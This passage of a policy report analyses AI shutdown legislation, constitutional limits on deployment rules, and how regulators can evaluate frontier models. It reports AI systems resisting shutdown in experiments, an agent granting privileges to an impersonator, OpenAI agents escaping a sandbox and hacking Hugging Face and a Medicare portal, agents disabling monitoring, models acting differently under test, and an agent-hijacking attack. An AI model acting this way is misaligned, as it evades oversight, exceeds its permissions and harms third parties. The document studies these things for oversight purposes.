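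The second reading seems more likely, since Congress would presumably ban open weights explicitly if it meant to. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, expressly limited its shutdown duty to versions the developer controlled. Lieu said the bill was urgent because of hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", in an August interview quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). An emergency power therefore can't replace a rule that applies before weights are published.

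Hosted models also cause difficulties when several companies run parts of the same system. An AI agent usually consists of a model and a separate program that sends it requests and acts on its answers. Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on one company's cloud, using a model hosted by another. If officials order the developer to cut off the model, the program may still carry out purchasing instructions it has already received, and it may be able to switch to another developer's model. If they shut down the program's server instead, somebody can restart the program elsewhere. Neither step cancels payments already made.

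Voluntary cooperation can help, but it is fragile. Security companies, internet registries and others worked together against the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Stopping a system can also cause harm. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec shut off the fuel to a burning locomotive on a parked oil train and, following railway instructions, switched off its electrical breakers. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. If a power company depended on a model to balance its grid, an abrupt shutdown could be similarly dangerous. The Kill Switch Act would make the secretary consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. But an order itself would only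 have to be proportionate to the incident, and the Act would not expressly require anyone to weigh the damage a shutdown would do.

A model might also interfere with its own shutdown. Some models have done so in controlled experiments in order to finish a task, and clearer instructions have not reliably prevented it. The experiments were artificial, nobody knows how common such interference would be in ordinary use, and Perez found only two incidents of resistance among his 1,213. Still, a stop should not depend on the model's cooperation. A model's output has no effect until ordinary software acts on it, so engineers can halt an agent by cancelling its passwords or cutting its connections, provided the agent can't alter those controls. The controls must also verify who is giving the order. One agent handed its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match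 the owner's.

### Misuse and false reassurance

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to stop a cyberattack immediately, and "far more likely" that officials would misuse it. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". A 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because critics feared that a government with so much control might restrict speech.

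Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, and his office describes the use of export law in June as awkward. The comparison supports him, because Lutnick published no criteria for his order, while the bill lists the qualifying incidents, requires a proportionate response and provides for review. But an official who found those conditions inconvenient could still try export law, because the bill doesn't make its procedure exclusive. The FRONTIER Act would do so for imminent catastrophic risks. The bill's category of unintended goals is also vague, and an official could exploit it to target a disfavoured company.

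Thierer is probably right about attacks that are over in minutes, since the secretary must first establish what happened and consult two other officials. An order could still limit an incident that lasts for days. His prediction about minimum standards is harder to assess. A legal minimum can reduce safety if companies already exceed it and then relax their precautions. But Perez read the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that none provides for halting a model already in use, so these companies may have few precautions of this kind to relax. The greater danger may be that customers and officials treat a working off switch as evidence that a model is safe.

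Thierer also worries that the bill would burden American companies while leaving Chinese ones free. The text isn't limited to American companies, so it could apply to a Chinese developer that offered a hosted model and met the revenue test, though an order against that developer could be harder to enforce. The sponsors' supporters expect the bill to help developers commercially. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares it to a car's brakes and argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in higher-stakes markets. That is plausible for hospitals or banks, but if customers value the ability that much, developers have a reason to build it without a law. Moran makes a more modest case in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), calling for "achievable policy" that keeps humans able to control what they build while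 AI continues to advance.

### Orders to other companies, and plans for failure

Perez would extend emergency powers beyond developers to cloud companies, sites that host models and services that connect agents to their tools. Every company in a position to stop an agent would have to maintain a way to do so, and these companies would agree on a plan for acting together before deployment. An agency could order them to interrupt a specified activity if this was necessary to avert serious and imminent harm. Regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence needed for that decision.

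Each order would have to state its reasons, the conditions for resuming operation, and who could certify that the company had met them. It would also have to limit disruption to other users, and it would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary.

This would close some of the gaps in the Kill Switch Act. Officials could act before harm occurred, and could stop copies of an open-weight model running on large commercial clouds, though not those on private machines. But they would have to predict harm, which is harder than confirming that an incident has happened. A cloud company may also be unable to tell which of a customer's programs is the dangerous agent. If it shuts down the whole account, it may also take the customer's payroll or medical records offline.

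Some attempts to stop a system will fail or come too late, so Perez adds a second layer of protection, made up of backup channels for stopping the system and measures to contain and repair damage already under way. In one of his scenarios, an agent that controls energy supplies diverts power from the desalination plants that provide most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover even after the agent is switched off. In the meantime, people need stored water and operators who can run the equipment without AI.

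Such reserves are expensive, and a utility may be tempted to cut them after a few years without an emergency. They are also useful in emergencies that AI did not cause, such as the bacterial bloom that shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026.

### Turning a model back on

The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the model's weights so that the developer could restart it later, but the bill contains no rule for resuming operation. An order would apparently last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when it had to negotiate the return of Fable 5 without a published standard to meet.

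Perez models a better rule on the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, days after the second of two fatal crashes and before anyone had established the cause. In November 2020, it allowed each plane to fly again once specified repairs had been made. The grounding order had set no date for their return. Airlines had to show that the risk had been removed, but they did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish.

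For AI, that proof would often be weaker. Suppose the secretary shuts down a model because it hid its actions from a monitoring system. The developer retrains it, and an independent evaluator finds no concealment in 1,000 test tasks. As with Tern's filter, a clean run of tests doesn't rule out a low failure rate. The true rate could still be just under 0.3%, or almost 3,000 concealed actions a day if customers gave the model a million tasks daily. The model might also behave better in tests than in use. It would be safer to bring the model back in stages, beginning with a few customers and close monitoring, than to restore it fully after one successful test.

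A resumption rule would need to specify what evidence the developer must provide, who checks it, how quickly the agency must answer and whether the model can return in stages. It would also have to cover new versions with the same fault, or the developer could release one under another name. If orders expire automatically, as Perez proposes, a dangerous model could return because the agency missed a deadline, but without automatic expiry a developer that has fixed the fault could wait indefinitely for permission. Requiring the agency to renew each order on current evidence is probably better, provided it has the staff to test the repaired model in time.

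## Which constitutional and administrative rules limit a deployment statute?

No American court has ruled on a statute that forbids the release of a frontier model, so lawyers have to infer the limits from cases about encryption programs, film censorship, power plants and pesticides. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, do this for two policies that they consider sound: requiring official approval before a developer releases a model, and classifying dangerous AI research as secret. They conclude that free speech protections are the largest obstacle to classification and that slow administrative procedure is the largest obstacle to the approval requirement. Court decisions in 2026 are broadly consistent with these conclusions, but they also suggest that courts could strike down an approval law on free speech grounds if it badly defined the dangers it was meant to prevent, and that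 hearings matter more than Mark and Scher expected.

### Is a model speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders or licensing rules that stop speech before anyone can hear it. A ban on releasing a model is a prior restraint only if releasing a model is speech.

The leading cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required an export licence to publish it online. Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A federal court in California held in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999. The panel found the licensing rules unconstitutional because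 they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which still stands, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what a program does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

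Mark and Scher think this reasoning covers a developer's training code but not a model's weights, because engineers write and discuss the code, but nobody learns an idea by reading trillions of decimals. They compare weights to a program's object code, which they read *Bernstein* as leaving unprotected. The panel's holding concerned only source code, so the case supports them less than it seems to. The First Amendment also protects songs, even though a song on a phone is a string of numbers that nobody reads. One difference is that the song file reproduces what a musician recorded, while the weights can produce text that no person has written or chosen.

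In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues for more First Amendment protection on the ground that developers make editorial decisions when they select training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some of a social media company's decisions about which posts to show as protected editing. Barthold also relies on the public's right to receive information from any source. Lower courts may not go that far. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law on children's personalised feeds. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, Masnick (2026) criticises the decision for protecting a company's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one.

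Courts have said even less about a model's answers. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after talking to a Character.AI chatbot, saying she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled, and argues that many outputs deserve protection. The free speech group FIRE objected that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Because her position was provisional, a legislator would be unwise to rely on it.

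### How strict would a court be?

The government can still win if a court accepts that a release is speech. A rule based on the content of the speech must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply an easier test to content-neutral rules.

Mark and Scher expect an approval law to contain rules about both conduct and content. Testing whether a model can escape its operator's control mostly concerns conduct, while testing whether it will explain how to grow a pathogen depends on the content of its answers. They still expect the government to win a challenge to the pathogen test, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring the government to prove that the groups were about to attack.

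In September 2026, a federal judge held that Montana's ban on deceptive AI images of candidates within 60 days of an election probably violated the First Amendment. A political committee had sued after complaints about its mailers, which showed candidates with Pride flags. According to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026), Judge Susan Watters based her ruling partly on the law's exemption for satire and parody. Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* reports that she also objected to the law treating equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked or promoted a candidate.

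Those were political messages that people had chosen to send, and they are much easier to defend than a model's instructions for making a virus. But the ruling still shows the legal risk of a statute that lists many dangers. If an agency could refuse a model because it might erode civil liberties, one of the risks named in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could say that officials were judging the model's politics. A refusal based on how much the model measurably helped with a pathogen would be much less open to that challenge.

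### Licences, bans and open weights

Courts distinguish a licensing system from an outright ban on publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers usually quote the test from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, under which the government may stop publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A government that classified AI research and then tried to stop a scientist from publishing it would face a similar test. Mark and Scher doubt that it could pass without hard evidence that AI could do such damage.

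In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. An injunction against one AI developer would be equally pointless once someone else had published comparable model weights.

The main precedent on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Under *Freedman*, the official must decide quickly, go to court to prevent a showing, and prove that the film is unprotected. Later cases also require clear standards. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), an official applying a content-neutral licensing rule does not have to go to court first, but the rule still needs definite standards that a court can review. An approval law can be written this way, which is why Mark and Scher regard free speech as a manageable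 obstacle.

They treat open-weight release and hosted access alike, but open weights are probably the harder case. Like developers who release weights, Bernstein and Junger wanted to put files online for others to study and change. A ban on publishing weights stops publication for everyone, including researchers who want to examine the model. With a hosted model, an official can require vetting for one group of customers, block one ability or suspend the service for a week. A court can more easily accept such limited restrictions as narrowly tailored, and the developer can keep publishing its research.

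A ban on publishing weights might instead be easier to defend than an order shutting down a chatbot. If weights are merely a tool and answers are speech, the ban affects only the tool, while the shutdown deprives users of answers. The government also has a stronger reason to act before weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterward. In 2015 a federal judge in Texas declined to suspend federal restrictions on publishing computer files for 3D-printed guns. Like weights, those files matter mainly for what a machine does with them. A well-supported ban on a particular open-weight release could therefore survive, though a permanent ban on all such releases would be much harder to defend.

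The First Amendment also applies when a legislature relies on lawsuits after release. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* points out that *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) applied the amendment to civil damages because fear of ruinous awards makes speakers censor themselves. But courts treat liability with less suspicion than a ban, because the developer can still publish and risk being sued.

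### Clear authority from Congress

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require an agency to point to clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the electricity industry from coal to other sources.

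Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to approval of frontier models, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency could restrict releases generally, and that the Defense Production Act is a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to increase supply, not to hold products back. The Commerce Department nevertheless used export law to take two models offline in June 2026. No court ruled on that order, so their legal conclusion may still be right, but an agency with doubtful authority can evidently control what a developer does for several weeks.

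The courts have also stopped deferring to agencies on what statutes mean. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that, and judges now decide for themselves, although they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. If a statute told an agency to "promote the safe deployment" of AI, and the agency read this as a power to forbid the publication of weights, it would very likely lose in court. A statute saying that the agency "may prohibit the publication of model weights" on a stated finding would leave little doubt about the agency's statutory authority.

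Courts exercising independent judgment can still read a statute against the company, as the D.C. Circuit did when it interpreted "manipulate" broadly in the Anthropic case. A drafter who wants a narrow power should therefore use narrow wording, because a court may not narrow broad wording.

### Rules, reasons and hearings

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments, respond to them and explain the result. A court can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary and capricious", for instance because the agency ignored an important part of the problem.

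By Mark and Scher's account, these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting drafting time: up to 90 for White House review of a significant proposal, 30 to 60 for public comment, and up to 90 for review of the final version. A separate law on government paperwork applies when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people. The steps they list under that law add up to 208 days, plus about 60 for a final review. An agency could not easily avoid the law by pointing to the small number of frontier developers, because the regulations under it presume that a general rule reaches at least ten people.

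The administration's record on AI supports the complaint. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted in June that the Federal Trade Commission was over two months late with a statement that President Trump had ordered. A delay at the Commerce Department was also holding up the Federal Communications Commission.

This delay applies only to the general rules, though. Once the standards exist, the agency can decide on each model through adjudication, which needs no public comment. Congress could also write the first standards into the statute. Mark and Scher want it to exempt the agency from most of these steps. An agency can already skip public comment for "good cause", as aviation officials did when they barred pilots who posed security risks. But a court struck down the federal mask rule for travellers in 2022 partly because health officials had misused that exception. Full exemption would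 also prevent outside experts from correcting a bad test before the agency used it, a protection that matters because the tests are immature.

The Constitution also requires due process, which normally means notice and a fair hearing before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the private interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the burden that more procedure would place on the state. A developer that has never had permission to release a model may have no property interest in releasing it, while one already selling a model has a much stronger claim. Officials can act first in an emergency, as in a 1908 Supreme Court case over Chicago's seizure of food it considered rotten, but they must offer a hearing afterwards.

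Mark and Scher's summary calls the due process concerns for approval "negligible", which now looks too confident. The government argued national security in both Anthropic cases, but one court required a hearing before the company's exclusion, while the other accepted one afterwards. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that Judge Lin agreed officials deserve deference on national security but found that their own words showed a different motive. A national security claim is more likely to justify delaying a hearing than to excuse a lack of evidence.

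Developers also face practical limits when they challenge a law. Watters confined her order to the Montana plaintiffs because the Supreme Court had restricted nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). A victory for one developer therefore might not exempt others from the law. In Minnesota, xAI challenged a law that bans software for creating fake nude images and sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that the judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violated free speech, and xAI appealed.

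### Trade secrets and takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, but a ban on releasing a model would rarely count as a taking. For regulations that leave the owner in possession, courts apply *Penn Central* (1978) and consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A company that can't release a model can still limit its loss by using the model internally, releasing a safer version or offering it to vetted customers. It also knows that governments are considering restrictions, which makes it harder to claim that it reasonably expected to release the model freely. Even if the company won, the usual remedy would be money rather than permission to release the model.

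Compulsory disclosure is riskier for the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. A pesticide company that submitted test data knowing that officials might disclose it had no takings claim, but it could have one for data submitted under a promise of confidentiality. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers who had to surrender part of their crop to sell the rest. A developer would rely on *Horne*, and the government on *Monsanto*. The government would have the better argument if it demanded safety data about a dangerous capability, but a weaker one if it demanded the weights and then used them for its own purposes.

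### What a single state may do

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against outside businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law is also invalid if its burden on that trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. California could similarly forbid a developer from selling a dangerous model to Californians, even if the developer changed the model everywhere as a result.

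Open weights are again harder to regulate, because the provider of a hosted service can try to block users in one state, but a file on a public website is available in all fifty. A state far from the developer that restricted their release would in effect be deciding for the whole country. California has a stronger basis for regulating companies that train and publish their models there.

A lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 AI law nearly produced a ruling on these questions. The law required developers of AI used in decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care against discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports xAI's claims that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's view of fairness, and would apply to any system that affected even one Colorado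 resident. The Justice Department joined the case, claiming that the law itself required racial and sexual discrimination.

Washington Legal Foundation counts the case as a win for the government, but no judge accepted these arguments. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the pause in enforcement. On 14 May the governor signed a milder replacement. The lawsuit may well have influenced the legislature, but it did not settle what the Constitution allows.

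### The December 2025 order and the bills in Congress

The Justice Department was acting under Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. It does not itself cancel any state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress displaced state rules by statute. To defeat a state law in court, the task force must rely on the Constitution or a federal statute.

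On 1 July the FTC proposed a different route, a policy statement that federal rules implicitly displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no such authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still listed a court ruling on the task force's work or the FTC's theory as something to watch for in late November.

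States have mostly kept legislating despite the order. New York enacted the RAISE Act eight days after it was issued. Political pressure was more effective than the order in Utah, where a bill much like California's law passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

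Congress could displace state laws, but has been reluctant to do it broadly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The current measures differ a good deal in what they would leave to the states:

| Federal measure | Effect on state law | Could a state still forbid a dangerous release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and loss of some funds | Yes, unless a court strikes the law down |
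| FTC's proposed statement | Claims that some laws conflict with federal rules | Yes, unless a court accepts the claim |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Bars laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years | Probably not during that time |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Bars new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and approval before release | Not by requiring approval |
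| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's outline | Displaces only weaker state laws | Apparently yes |

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep general laws, protections for minors and rules for companies that use AI. In the debate that Keith reported, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's outline would satisfy Fiefia more than Schruers, and courts would have to decide when a state law is "more protective". That decision is easy if a state requires a report in 72 hours and the federal rule allows 15 days, but harder if a state bans a model that network defenders also need.

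### How European review differs

European courts would ask whether a restriction on a model was suitable for its aim, necessary, and not disproportionately harmful to the developer. They would weigh freedom of expression, property rights and the freedom to run a business. They apply no equivalent of the strong American presumption against prior restraint, and they have accepted precautionary measures when the science was uncertain. In 2002 an EU court upheld the withdrawal of an antibiotic from animal feed even though scientists had not proved that it endangered people. An American agency that relied on similar evidence to stop a publication would have a much weaker legal case.

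### A clause that might survive

A drafter who wanted to let a federal agency stop a dangerous release could write something like this:

- A covered developer must give the agency 30 days' notice before it offers a covered model to outsiders or publishes its weights.
- The agency may seek to prohibit or limit the release only if the model, as the developer plans to release it, would substantially increase people's ability to cause mass deaths or disable critical infrastructure, compared with models already available.
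- The agency may not consider the opinions a model expresses, and must choose the least restrictive measure that would work.
- To stop a release, the agency must give written reasons and apply to a court within the 30 days. It has the burden of proof, and the court must rule within 14 days. If the agency does not apply, the developer may go ahead.
- The agency may suspend a hosted model at once if the danger is imminent, but must hold a hearing within seven days, and the suspension lapses after 30.
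- Officials may use weights and trade secrets only for the review, and must keep them confidential.

The express references to weights and outside access address the major questions doctrine. The short list of physical harms keeps officials from making the kind of political judgements that led to the defeat of Montana's law. The deadline and the burden of proof follow *Freedman*. Congress would still have to specify whether states may go further. It could also let the agency update its tests without full rulemaking, provided the agency publishes and explains each change.

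The clause's wording treats open weights and hosted models alike, but its effects would differ. The least restrictive measure will usually be a filter or a customer check for a hosted model, but it may be a complete ban for open weights, so the agency would need much better evidence to restrict them. If its tests could not show whether a model was dangerous, the agency would lose and the developer could publish the weights.

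## How can a regulator judge a model that only the developer fully understands?

An agency that must show that a release would create an "unreasonable risk" needs to know what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how the company uses it. Most of that evidence is in the developer's files. Some of it does not exist, because developers do not fully understand their own models. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in June and July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to recognise one of the intrusions as its own and up to eight weeks to recognise another.

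A regulator can hire its own testers, get independent evaluators into the company, or make the developer prove its case. How much it learns depends on who pays for the checking, who chooses the checker and who can publish the results.

### What outsiders can check

| Fact | What an outsider can check alone | What requires access | What the developer may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether a public model gives similar results | Raw results, failed runs, tests without safeguards | How the model will behave outside the tests |
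| Safeguards | Whether known tricks get past them | How the filters work and which users they exempt | Tricks that nobody has found |
| Logs | Traces on the outsider's own computers | Records of what the developer's agents did | What is in records that nobody has read |
| Internal use | Very little beyond what the company publishes | Which models staff use, for what, and with what permissions | How far the models have influenced the company's work |
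| Training plans | Hints, such as purchases of chips | The size, purpose and timing of the next training run | Which abilities the run will produce |

Outsiders can prove more easily that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, because failed attempts to misuse it don't rule out a later success.

Full access to a model would not remove a regulator's uncertainty about how it behaves. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, told NPR that evaluations become less accurate as testers move from one model to a system of several agents, because each step adds new sources of variation. Models may also behave differently when they recognise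 a test.

### Two intrusions that OpenAI was slow to recognise

There were warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, OpenAI's agents began trying to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents had reached the open internet by 26 May and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI's technical report lists another warning from early July, when agents compromised Artifactory, a system that stores software packages, and caused an outage.

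The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 20 July, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers.

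The other intrusion was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without a public model's usual safeguards. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

| | Attack on Hugging Face | Access to the Medicare portal |
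|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 11–13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) |
| When OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When public authorities were told | By 16 July, when Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare |
| When the public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | Late September |

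The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports the complaint to law enforcement. The Australian dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) and from documents that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Of the 92 days between the breach and that date, 83 passed before OpenAI sent the email, so a faster government response could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

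Hugging Face's security staff spotted the attack within days, but Services Australia apparently noticed nothing. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first.

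Few regulators could afford a search like the one OpenAI ran after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while searching the records of billions of test and training runs. The evidence had been in its own systems for weeks without anyone recognising it. By early October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, with about 7,000 dedicated chips and some 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified over 100 organisations.

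### Why internal deployment is the weakest point

When a developer releases a model, a regulator has a date on which to ask for a report, and customers may notice if something goes wrong. Internal use provides neither check, and it often involves the least restricted models. OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards for the hacking tests. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was, according to OpenAI (2026), an internal-only research prototype "never intended for public release", so a law requiring approval before release would not have applied to it.

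Officials can struggle even to describe such a system. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), which announced that the state's attorney general had joined other states in demanding answers, stated that OpenAI had "released" the model. This may only be loose wording, but whether a model has been released determines which duties apply under several frontier AI laws.

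California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, got further with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His office served one on OpenAI in October and sued the company on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this is the company's own count and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 attacks.

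Bonta claims that the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI lacks transparency. OpenAI says that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" and that every major AI company faces the same difficulty (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can do that, even a regulator with every log may have an incomplete record.

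The broadest outside examination of internal use so far was voluntary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working towards an answer). In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR considered what harm the agents could do, why they might attempt it and whether they would have the opportunity. It also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. According to the report, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

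METR published the report on 19 May, a week before OpenAI's team saw agents on the open internet. An annual or even quarterly inspection can easily miss a change like that, so a regulator would need continuous access or quick reports between inspections.

### Volkswagen and the value of independent tests

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that passed American laboratory tests but polluted heavily on the road. The company's software recognised a test from signals such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed, and fully activated the emission controls only during the test.

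The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, exposed the difference by hiring engineers at West Virginia University for less than $100,000. In 2013 the engineers put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

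The group published the results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled nearly 500,000 cars that December, but California's regulators tested the cars again and found that they still polluted too much. State and federal officials then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to cheat, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

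Engineers found that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted more on the road than in laboratory tests, without needing the company's source code or cooperation. Regulators could then withhold approval for new models until Volkswagen explained the difference. Evaluators can similarly compare a hosted model's behaviour in formal tests and in ordinary work, and a government could withhold a contract or an approval until the developer explains any difference.

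But anyone can rent a Jetta to test it, whereas the prototype that attacked Hugging Face wasn't available outside OpenAI. The law also set a limit for nitrogen oxides in grams per mile, which the engineers could measure reliably, but there is no agreed limit on how much a model may help a hacker. And an evaluator who found that a model behaved differently in tests and in use would still have to establish whether the developer had intended it.

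Government institutes are the closest equivalent to California's emissions laboratory. Taxpayers fund them, but the American and British institutes get early access only under voluntary agreements, so developers still influence what they see and when. (The European Commission can demand access, but has not yet used its power to evaluate a model.)

Government testers who are given access can find flaws that the company missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute tested ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The testers found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI published this account itself, and a company may be less keen to publicise a flaw it can't fix.

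More outside testing also creates more opportunities for accidents. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had reported incidents in which models exceeded the intended limits of an evaluation. Some of these tests lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. A law that requires such tests should also set security standards for the testers.

### Boeing's delegated inspectors

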